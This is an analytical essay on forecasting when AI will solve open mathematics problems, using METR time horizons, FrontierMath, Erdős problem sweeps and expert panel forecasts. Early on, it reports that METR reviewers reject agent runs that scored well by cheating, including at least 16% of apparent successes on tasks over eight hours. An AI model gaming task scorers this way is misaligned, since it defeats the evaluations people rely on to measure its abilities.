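1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For some tasks METR has to use estimates.
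3. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs that scored well by cheating.
4. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that gives the AI's chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours; agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

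A METR team including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best models had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and more recent growth has been faster. In January 2026 METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks, which changed the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimate for the period after 2023 as 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. The estimated doubling time therefore depends on the tasks and on where the trend line starts.

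METR's tasks can't reliably measure the newest models. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In February 2026 it first put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, according to Metavert, and in March it corrected an error in its analysis, which lowered the figure to about 12. Even after that correction, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). There are few very long tasks, and METR has often had to guess how long people would need for them. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for an earlier group of leading models, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon a lot. Cheating is also a problem on tasks longer than eight hours, where reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had scored as successes, according to Metavert.

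METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. It published the results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which describes these capabilities as also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do worse when a task calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

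### From five hours to a working year

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Call it five hours. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a certain open problem is a 2,000-hour task, which is about a year's work for one person. If the horizon doubles every D months, the time it takes to grow from L₀ to L is

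D × log₂(L/L₀).

Here L/L₀ is 2,000/5, or 400, which is about 8.6 doublings. At seven months per doubling, the growth would take five years and end in late 2030. At four months, it would take just under three years and end in autumn 2028. At METR's doubling time of 89 days, it would end around the start of 2028.

The date also depends on the target length, which is harder to justify than the doubling time:

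| Target length | Doublings from 5 hours | Years at 7 months each | Years at 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours (a month's work) | 5.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 hours (six months) | 7.6 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | 8.6 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 20,000 hours (ten years) | 12.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| 200,000 hours (a hundred years) | 15.3 | 8.9 | 5.1 |

Making the target ten times longer adds 3.3 doublings, or 23 months at the slower pace and 13 at the faster one. A tenfold error in the target therefore moves the date fairly little, but only because the calculation assumes that exponential growth continues throughout.

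Under METR's definition of a task, the target can't be set by adding up all the hours that mathematicians have spent on a problem. A thousand one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because people could divide them up. Much of the work on a famous problem is also repetition, as each newcomer tries the ideas that failed for the last one.

Equal multiples of human time also may not be equal steps in difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, task length made almost no difference to difficulty for an AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The relationship was roughly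 linear elsewhere, but we can't infer from this what it looks like at 2,000 hours.

The trend has been hard to extend even over a single year and without having to predict a real-world event. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest horizon at the end of the year. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied slightly less than 20 hours. She raised this to 24 in case growth had sped up, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and by early March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. However, the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that its horizon could be barely longer than Opus 4.5's or 13 times as long.

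### FrontierMath

A forecaster interested in mathematics might prefer FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult problems with answers that a program can check. The problems are divided into four tiers of increasing difficulty. When the benchmark launched in November 2024, leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) reports that in December 2025 OpenAI gave GPT-5.2's score on Tiers 1 to 3 as 40.3%. In 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on Tier 4.

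Extending such scores requires choosing the shape of the curve. A straight line through 2% and 40.3%, which are 13 months apart, would reach 79% in another 13 months, in January 2027, and later pass the maximum of 100%. Forecasters often extend the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead. The log-odds rose by 3.5 over the first 13 months, and the same rise by January 2027 would take the score to about 96%. The log-odds line looks like the better guide because a model had already reached 98% on harder problems before that date, but two points are very little to base a trend on.

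It is less clear whether a model with a high score can do research. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, argued in an interview with Epoch AI that the same problem tests different things in people and in models. A person who doesn't know an intermediate result has to realise that it might exist and then prove it or find it, which takes a lot of reasoning, whereas a model may have memorised it from the literature. Litt thought anyone who matched the models' scores on FrontierMath would probably be a very successful researcher, which the models at the time were not.

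Epoch's own data supported him. Epoch rates how much background knowledge and creativity each problem requires, and how much work it takes to execute the solution. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did worse on problems with higher ratings for background and execution, but its results did not correlate with the creativity rating. GPT-5 and other models showed the same pattern.

Still, models reached near-perfect scores on the hardest tier in the same year that AI proved famous theorems. A forecaster who had naively taken such scores as a sign that these proofs were close would have been right. The newer models may have learned to reason better, or knowledge and persistence may achieve more in research than Litt thought. The scores can't distinguish these explanations, and now that they are close to 100% they can't measure further progress either.

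### From contest problems to research

Two days after OpenAI announced that a model had reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad, Litt cautioned that contestants spend an average of 1.5 hours on each problem, while high-quality research takes months or years (reposted on Willison's blog, 2025). He listed obstacles that might lie between the two, including long-term planning, consistency and a lack of training data. He wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon, but that some or all of the obstacles might soon be overcome.

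Litt did not turn this into a date, but time horizons make it easy to do so. If the research takes six months of work, or 1,000 hours, AI's time horizon had to double about 9.4 times from 1.5 hours. Counting from July 2025, it would reach 1,000 hours in January 2031 if it doubled every seven months, or in September 2028 if it doubled every four. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis 16 months after Litt's comment. The calculation would have given that date only if the horizon had doubled about every seven weeks.

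This test is not perfectly fair, because Alpöge steered the project and Claude did not do months of research alone. But human time also seems to be a poor measure of how hard mathematics is for an AI. Litt himself told Epoch AI that it was not a great way to think about difficulty. He expected professional mathematicians to take longer than the best students on many Olympiad problems, because contestants choose from a limited set of techniques while a researcher will try anything. He thought the best way to judge difficulty might be to look at the proof afterwards. Forecasters don't have the proof yet, and Litt also saw a danger that people could dismiss any problem an AI solves as having been easy.

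In the same interview, Litt suggested a more specific link. He said models could not yet do any task that takes a person six months, but once they could do software tasks on that scale, he would not be surprised to see them do high-quality mathematical research as well. Models did the mathematical research before they reached that scale in software. According to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the AI commentator Benjamin Todd recently estimated a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful available models, which is about a week of work and well short of six months.

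### One success in a thousand attempts

Part of the explanation may be that an open problem needs only one success. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of completing a 4-hour task and a 50% chance of completing a 16-hour task. Its odds of success are then 4 to 1 at 4 hours and 1 to 1 at 16 hours, so the odds halve each time the task length doubles. If this continues, the odds are 1 to 1,000 at 16,000 hours, or about eight years of work. A thousand independent attempts at such a task would have a 63% chance of producing at least one success.

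A 50% horizon of 16 hours could therefore be consistent with solving problems a thousand times longer, if someone can pay for the attempts and identify the correct one. Lean can check the attempts when the problem calls for a mathematical proof. If people had to check them all by hand, going through 999 failures might take more work than the success was worth.

The calculation is optimistic in two ways. Attempts by the same model are not independent, since GPT-5 failed some tasks every time. Also, nobody has measured the far end of the curve. METR (2026) notes that its logistic fit has only two parameters, so it can't fit the success rates on very short and very long tasks separately. The true chance at 16,000 hours could be zero. But the example shows why a forecaster should not assume a problem will stay open until the 50% horizon reaches its length.

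### Scores and ordinary work

For work that isn't easy to check, benchmarks have tended to make AI look more useful than it was. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on real tasks from projects they knew well, and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it made them 19% slower. Afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20%. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports the slowdown alongside the exponential growth in time horizons.

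A time horizon leaves out much of what determined those results. METR notes that to convert it into a speed-up, you would need to know how long people spend writing prompts, waiting for the AI, checking its output and writing code themselves.

The trial used models from early 2025, and METR has had trouble repeating it with better ones. Developers have become less willing to be randomly assigned to work with or without AI, according to the summary site Rosa Del Mar (2026). Those who refuse may well be the ones AI helps most, in which case a new trial would understate the benefit. METR therefore tried another design in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), where everyone used AI but the model was randomly assigned. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in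 eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This suggests that newer models help more, but the pilot covered a single task and had no group working without AI.

Records from inside AI companies give a more direct comparison. Naam calculates that AI has an 80% success rate on real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long. If these ratios stayed constant, they would only delay a forecast, by about five doublings for a factor of 33. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend would predict. A forecaster would then need to use a different doubling time for real work as well as adding a delay.

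Other figures from OpenAI look more favorable to the trend. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that from March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so at success rates of around a quarter to a third, the horizon more than doubled in seven months. The agents are improving quickly at tasks they sometimes complete but are slower to become reliable, so a forecaster has to know whether the event requires occasional success or reliability.

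Epoch AI ran a similar check using tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. Models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. If two models with similar index scores can differ by 17 points on real tasks, we can't use the index to predict precisely when a model will be good enough.

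Low scores on real work can rise quickly too. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test in which human judges compare AI work on freelance projects with what a paid professional delivered. The best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the test came out, and Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%.

### When a trend deserves weight

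Trends can give good dates. Litt told Epoch AI that some computational number theorists predict the year a problem will be solved by working out when computers will be fast enough, and that their predictions are reasonably accurate. One such problem is writing a given whole number as a sum of three cubes. Mathematicians know roughly how much computing each case requires, and computing power had grown steadily for decades, with an industry working to keep it growing. The forecasts relied on a stable trend, a tested link between that trend and the solution, and growth that was likely to continue.

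Time horizons grew fairly steadily from 2019 to early 2025, and METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But the doubling time has since fallen from 7 months to between 3 and 4.5 months, depending on the estimate, and this alone makes the projected date for a 2,000-hour task two to three years earlier. The data also can't show when growth will level off, because a curve that levels off looks exponential early on.

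The link between time horizons and open problems is much weaker. The time-horizon calculation gave a date for research mathematics that was years too late, while the same benchmark overstated what AI could reliably do in ordinary research. Correcting for one of these errors would make the other worse. Forecasters could test the link for mathematics with Epoch's collection of open problems, for which mathematicians have guessed how long a well-suited expert would need. If AI solves the problems expected to take weeks well before those expected to take years, these estimates have some value for predicting when it will solve the rest. Until someone shows this, a date from the doubling formula deserves little weight for an open problem, even if the trend continues.

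The inputs could change in either direction. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports METR's finding that AI development at Anthropic is now very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. If that feedback strengthens, the doubling time could shrink further. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and according to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

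Growth that depends on spending has a limit. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of coding agents cost $1,500 in September 2026 and $2,400 in October. If it kept growing at that rate for another year, it would cost more than $600,000 a day.

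## What does a record of solved problems add?

Forecasting from a record of real problems that AI has solved takes less guesswork than forecasting from a benchmark score, because those successes are the same kind of event as the one being forecast. The AI also can't have memorised the answer to a problem that was truly open.

Solved problems are hard to forecast from because they are not a random sample of open ones. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, a lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put the claim about AI's abilities as a template: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, with some success rate and some level of quality. Evidence helps a forecaster to the extent that it makes each "some" specific.

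Tao complained in the lecture that most of the evidence so far does not do this. *FrontierMath Erdős* quotes him as saying, "Successes are announced and failures are not." Companies often leave out the cost and the amount of human guidance, and it can be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. A useful record would therefore list every problem attempted, how hard experts thought it was beforehand, what people contributed, who checked the answers, and the cost of all attempts, including failed ones.

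### Ten solutions out of 20, or out of 700

Suppose a company announces that its AI has solved ten open problems but doesn't say how many it tried. If it tried 20, the success rate is 50%, though with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anything from 27% to 73%. If it tried 700, the rate is 1.4%, with a plausible range of 0.7% to 2.6%. A forecaster would give the AI an even chance of solving the next similar problem in the first case and about one chance in 70 in the second.

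If an AI attempted 700 problems and solved ten, those ten were probably among the easiest for it. A problem harder than most of the 700 would then have less than a 1.4% chance of being solved by that AI.

Mistakes in checking also matter more when there are more failed attempts. Suppose checkers wrongly accept 1% of faulty proofs. Out of ten faulty proofs, they would accept 0.1 on average. Out of about 690, they would accept about seven, so most of the ten announced solutions would be wrong. Checking proofs in Lean almost eliminates this risk, provided that the formal statement matches the original problem.

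If each attempt costs $300, a solution costs $600 in the first case and $21,000 in the second. Even $21,000 may be a low price for solving a problem that people care about. A steady flow of solutions is therefore possible even with a low success rate, but the low rate limits the chance that any particular problem will be solved.

Selection is less of a worry when people name the problem in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign for decades, in a comment that the blogger thezvi reprints in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. So nobody could have picked the problem afterwards on the grounds that it suited AI.

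### Google DeepMind's sweeps of the Erdős problems

In December 2025 Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran the research agent Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. They reported what happened at each stage:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own checker passed as possibly correct | 212 |
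| Answers that people could mark as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new | 5 |

Fifty of the 63 correct answers were worthless because they addressed a misreading of the question, or a question that the website or Erdős himself had stated wrongly. Eight of the remaining 13 were already in the literature. Three of the five new ones settled only part of a problem, and the team's experts thought none of the five would make a research paper on its own.

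*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating 13/700 as a success rate for proofs, since the 13 include solutions already in the literature and the 700 include problems that were not really open. Counting only new solutions gives 5/700, or 0.7%. That figure could be too low, because people didn't grade the other 488 answers and may have missed some correct ones. It could also be too high, because the number of new solutions was once nine and fell as the team found earlier solutions. Searching the literature took longer than checking the mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* later put the number of new solutions at four.

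Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty". For example, a 1981 paper had answered problem 1089 in an offhand remark, and its authors apparently didn't know that Erdős had asked the question. Liu likewise says that mathematicians generally regard the Erdős problems that GPT-5.2 Pro solved that winter as low-hanging fruit. At that point, the record showed that AI could work through a long list of neglected questions, but gave little evidence of whether it could solve problems that experts had tried hard to solve.

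Hobbyists and undergraduates using public models produced most of the other new solutions before May 2026, which surprised Bloom. Nobody has a full count of their failed attempts. In one early false success, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced on Christmas morning that an AI had solved problem 333, but within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had published the answer in 1977.

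In May 2026 a separate DeepMind team reported that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. The team used only problems that someone had already written in formal code, so the proofs were easy to check, but the number of problems solved was not. *FrontierMath Erdős* explains that the nine were formal statements covering seven problems, only four of which were clearly resolved. In one case the answer depended on what "density" meant, and in another the agent had settled only a variant. Four out of 353 is 1.1%, less than half the reported rate of 2.5%. At $300 per attempt, all 353 would have cost about $106,000, or $26,000 per clearly resolved problem.

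*FrontierMath Erdős* was designed to avoid these ambiguities. Bloom picked 68 of the 652 problems still open, only those whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. Five AI models each had one attempt at every problem, with no human help, a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and a Lean check at the end. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%) and the others solved none. Astra's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 10%. The test may understate mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean.

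Bloom's website also gives a rough idea of how much AI had sped up the solving of problems. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems on the site went from open to solved, or between five and six a month. The number of solved problems then rose from 483 in January 2026 to 565 by about August, which is roughly 12 a month. If the size of the list is roughly constant, that suggests an effort multiplier of about two. This estimate is crude, since both counts include old solutions that people rediscovered and the site was also attracting more human effort. It is still far below 100, but an average over hundreds of problems can stay low even when a few hard ones are solved, and by then AI had solved some of the best-known problems on the list.

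### First Proof

A supposedly open problem may have no solution that anyone can find, or may already be solved in an old paper. First Proof avoids both difficulties because the mathematicians who contributed its lemmas had already proved them but not published the proofs. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues kept the answers to the first ten encrypted for a short time (*First Proof*, 2026). OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the contributors solved them.

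Aletheia's score of six out of ten on First Proof came two months after an agent of the same name found new answers to 0.7% of the Erdős problems. Most of the difference probably comes from the questions, though the agent may also have improved. Every First Proof question had a fairly short proof that someone had already found. A forecaster who applied the 60% rate to a famous open problem would be assuming that it also has a fairly short proof.

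The organisers treated the first batch as an informal experiment, setting no rules about human help and grading no answers. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the second, a formal benchmark of four systems: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses (programs that call public models) built by academic teams. The organisers ran the systems themselves. Thirty referees then judged 39 answers on correctness, novelty, exposition and citations, without knowing the source of each answer.

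Across the four systems, seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade, so the best single system may have solved fewer than seven. Tao cited only this result in his lecture as evidence of what AI can do. It is good evidence about the ordinary problems that come up in research, but weaker evidence about problems that the experts themselves are stuck on.

### From the unit distance conjecture to 722 manuscripts

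OpenAI's result of 20 May 2026 was on the unit distance problem, which the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon said probably every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about, so neglect could not explain it. Erdős had conjectured that, among n points in the plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n, as n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. OpenAI's model disproved this by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of n. Will Sawin, also at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

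OpenAI (2026) reports testing a general-purpose model on "a collection of Erdős problems", but not how many there were. We don't need that number to tell that the original success was not a rare stroke of luck, because GPT-5.5 Pro later disproved the conjecture in all eight trials. But people chose the conjecture for those trials because an AI had already solved it, so the perfect score doesn't show how well AI would do on the rest of the collection.

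On 1 August OpenAI released ten more results on problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding the solutions at about $2,000, or $200 each. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model wrote Lean proofs. OpenAI called the ten "a selection". According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems and failed, but OpenAI did not say how many. At $200 per problem, counting failures, each solution would have cost $2,000 if OpenAI tried 100 problems and $14,000 if it tried 700.

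Bloom had criticised using his list as a benchmark because the problems vary so much in difficulty. He counts two of the August solutions, along with the solution to the unit distance problem, as a "watershed moment" because all three problems were famous and had been the subject of many papers.

OpenAI did disclose the number of attempts behind its October release, which came from the run on about 4,000 problems that Aaronson described. *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, in The Indian Express, reports that the company published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. For nearly all of them, a single agent worked from a single prompt. The blog post *New Math from OpenAI*, by thezvi, adds that OpenAI has since withdrawn three manuscripts, leaving 719.

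The 722 manuscripts amount to 18% of the 4,000 problems, but several manuscripts can belong to one result. Counting the 372 results instead gives 9%, close to the 10% that Aaronson reported. Neither figure is exactly the share of problems solved, because some manuscripts report significant progress instead of a solution, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough.

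Many of these problems were prominent. By one ranking that thezvi cites, the release included 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. Even if the model tried all 500, it solved 18% of them, so its success rate on prominent problems was at least as high as on the whole list. Prominence is only a rough guide to difficulty, but this result is very different from what Feng and colleagues found ten months earlier.

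OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of about three hours of computing per result, which leaves out the failed attempts. If each of the 4,000 attempts took three hours, the total comes to about 32 hours for each of the 372 groups. Even that is a light effort compared with the earlier Navier–Stokes proof, which took a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computing. A success rate from three-hour attempts may therefore greatly understate the chance of solving a famous problem on which a company is willing to spend that much.

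OpenAI published Lean versions of many of the proofs and warned that some of the others may contain errors. All three withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs.

| Test | Attempted | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia on Erdős problems, December 2025 | 700 | 5 new | 0.7% |
| Aletheia on First Proof, February 2026 | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| DeepMind's formal sweep, reported May 2026 | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
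| Unit distance, May 2026 | undisclosed | 1 | unknown |
| First Proof second batch, four systems | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| OpenAI's August release | undisclosed | 10 | unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra on *FrontierMath Erdős* | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| OpenAI's October release | about 4,000 | 372 groups | 9% |

The last column doesn't show a trend, because the problems differ from row to row. The formal sweep's 2.5% doesn't mean AI got worse after First Proof, and GPT-6 Astra's 3% on problems Bloom chose for difficulty may be a greater achievement than 60% on lemmas. Measuring progress would require giving successive models the same problems under the same budget, which *FrontierMath Erdős* makes possible.

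### The Litt–Besiroglu bet

In March 2025 Daniel Litt bet against Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI. Besiroglu's side of the bet was that by March 2030 the best AI models would be able to write papers in number theory as good as those the *Annals of Mathematics* was publishing in 2025. Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, set out the terms:

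- The AI must do new research on its own, without detailed mathematical guidance.
- It may use up to $100,000 of computing per paper, with no adjustment for inflation.
- It must be able to do this repeatedly, although a single exceptional achievement, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis autonomously, would probably be enough.
- Litt decides who has won. He said that he would lean towards Besiroglu if the situation was unclear.

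Litt gave 3-to-1 odds, so he stood to lose three dollars for every dollar he could win. The bet is good only for someone who thinks the AI has less than a 25% chance.

In February 2026 Litt wrote that he now expected to lose. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reprints part of his explanation. He had been moving his dates earlier for a year, and now thought he had misjudged what existing models could do, "let alone near-future models". He doubted that any part of mathematical research was beyond AI in principle. But he thought models were still less original than the best mathematicians, and was unsure whether they could invent a new technique or ask the right question.

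If "expect to lose" means a probability above 50%, his probability for AI rose from at most 25% to more than 50% in 11 months, so the odds at least tripled. He changed his mind before the unit distance result, when the record consisted mostly of easy Erdős problems and the first batch of First Proof. Traders on Manifold, a prediction site, gave Besiroglu's side a 63% chance in April 2026, also before that result.

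The bet runs until March 2030, and neither man appears to have announced a settlement. The results since then favour Besiroglu, but each of the main ones raises a question that Litt would have to decide. One leading mathematician would have recommended the unit distance paper to the *Annals*, but the problem is in geometry, although the proof uses number theory. The work on the Riemann hypothesis is certainly number theory, but Alpöge steered it. The October release shows that an AI can produce results repeatedly and at low cost, so the main question is whether enough of its number theory meets the *Annals* standard.

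One trader asked whether the $100,000 limit applies to the successful attempt alone or to the average cost per success, including failed attempts. At $300 an attempt, even a 1% success rate would make that average $30,000, so Besiroglu could win under either reading if the papers are good enough.

### Leading indicators and how they mislead

AI solving harder problems is one sign that a solution may be getting closer. In January 2026 the new solutions were to minor Erdős problems. By May AI had solved a famous one, and by October it had solved dozens of prominent problems across mathematics. But AI can solve harder problems without improving, just because people make more attempts. If an AI has a 1% chance of solving each very hard problem, the chance of at least one success is about 10% when people try it on ten problems and 98% when they try it on 400. A forecaster should therefore look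 at the success rate within a fixed grade of difficulty. Experts should assign the grades beforehand, since a problem often looks easier once someone has solved it.

The amount of human help needed has also fallen. In December 2025, Barreto and his friend Liam Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they learned to prompt it as if the problem were easier than it was. Price then had a fresh copy of the chatbot check each answer, and repeated this until he had something workable. By October 2026, one prompt was usually enough.

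However, people may still be providing some of the help in other ways. Companies now build harnesses that automate the kind of checking Price did by hand, and people still choose the problems. The hardest problems may also continue to need more guidance than the average one. Alpöge steered the Riemann proof a month after AI had produced hundreds of results from single prompts.

Changes in scoring rules can also make human input appear to fall or rise. Until September 2026, Epoch AI's *Open Problems* credited AI with a solution only if the AI had worked entirely on its own, and otherwise credited humans. Epoch changed this policy after people solved several problems by actively directing an AI. Anyone plotting AI solutions over time would need to apply one rule to the whole series.

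Partial results on the target problem are the most specific indicator. The October release included a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and the full proof came the next month. In other cases the final step has taken longer. Soon after the unit distance disproof, Bloom and three other mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture for real numbers. The conjecture for integers was still open when Quanta Magazine described their work later that summer.

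How much a partial result should move a forecast depends on how common such results are among problems that stay open. In an invented example, a problem has a 10% chance of being solved within a year, and 80% of solutions follow a partial result by AI. Seeing a partial result raises the forecast to 64% if 5% of the problems that stay open for the year also have one, but only to 18% if 40% do. As AI works through thousands of problems at a time, partial results will become more common, and each one will probably be weaker evidence that a solution is coming.

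## How did forecasts for the Millennium Prize Problems turn out?

Many people published forecasts for the Millennium Prize Problems before AI had solved any of them, so we can compare those forecasts with what happened. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven problems, and Perelman had already proved the Poincaré conjecture. That left the Riemann hypothesis, P versus NP and four others. The Navier–Stokes problem is to determine whether a smoothly flowing fluid in three dimensions can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Yang–Mills problem is to find a rigorous mathematical basis for the theory behind particle physics. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture is about how many rational solutions certain cubic equations have, and the Hodge conjecture is about which features of a shape defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes of the same kind.

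### What the expert panel expected

The most careful forecasts came from FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, 277 experts and 58 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving one of the problems. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and members of the public gave similar answers. The experts were computer scientists, economists, and industry and policy think tank staff, so few were likely to be research mathematicians.

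Individual forecasts varied widely around the medians. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less. For 2040, the top tenth gave at least 95% and the bottom tenth gave no more than 10%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributed about half of the variation, across the questions where experts could express uncertainty, to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

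Experts with high forecasts often pointed to Olympiad gold medals and rising FrontierMath scores. They noted that computers can check mathematics, and thought that somewhat better language models, working with people and tools such as Lean, would be enough. Experts with low forecasts replied that a gifted student can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take up a whole career and remain unsolved. Many thought that the solutions would need new concepts, and some that AI would need a new architecture. A few noted that reinforcement learning needs problems whose answers can be scored, and said it was unclear how to train a model beyond the level of the people who set them.

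Part of the gap between 10% and 50% may also come from different readings of the question rather than different expectations about AI. Forecasters with high estimates tended to count any meaningful speed-up of human research as substantial assistance, while those with low estimates kept to the stricter wording.

The panel's medians are close to what one would expect from the historical record without AI. If each problem has a half-life of 100 years, the chance that someone would solve at least one of the six, counting from mid-September 2025, was 9% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 47% by the end of 2040. The panel probably did not reason this way, since LEAP reports that high forecasters mostly ignored base rates. But anyone who held the median view in effect expected AI to speed up progress very little before 2030. If they also allowed for the Clay Mathematics Institute's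 two-year wait, their 20% for 2030 implies an effort multiplier of about 1.6, which is still small.

### Mayland's 2%, 40% and 80%

Dan Mayland, who also worked on the panel's design, gave different forecasts. In his interview with FRI, he took "solved" to mean that the Clay Mathematics Institute had accepted the solution, so he lowered his forecast for 2027 to 2% because of the two-year wait.

He next looked for a base rate. The interviewer suggested one solution in 25 years, but Mayland objected that the problems were much older than the prizes. The Navier–Stokes equations date from 1822. He put the average age at about 100 years, with one problem solved, which he called "not exactly rapid progress". The interviewer's count was better, because the institute chose problems that were still open in 2000. None could have been solved earlier, so including those earlier years makes the rate look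 too low.

Mayland said he didn't know whether benchmarks were a useful guide. FrontierMath's hardest tier seemed to him closer to the Millennium problems than the Olympiad did, but the Millennium problems need deep thought over very long periods. He also reminded himself of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people can be easy for machines, and the reverse, so problems that look impossibly difficult to a person might be solved with enough computing.

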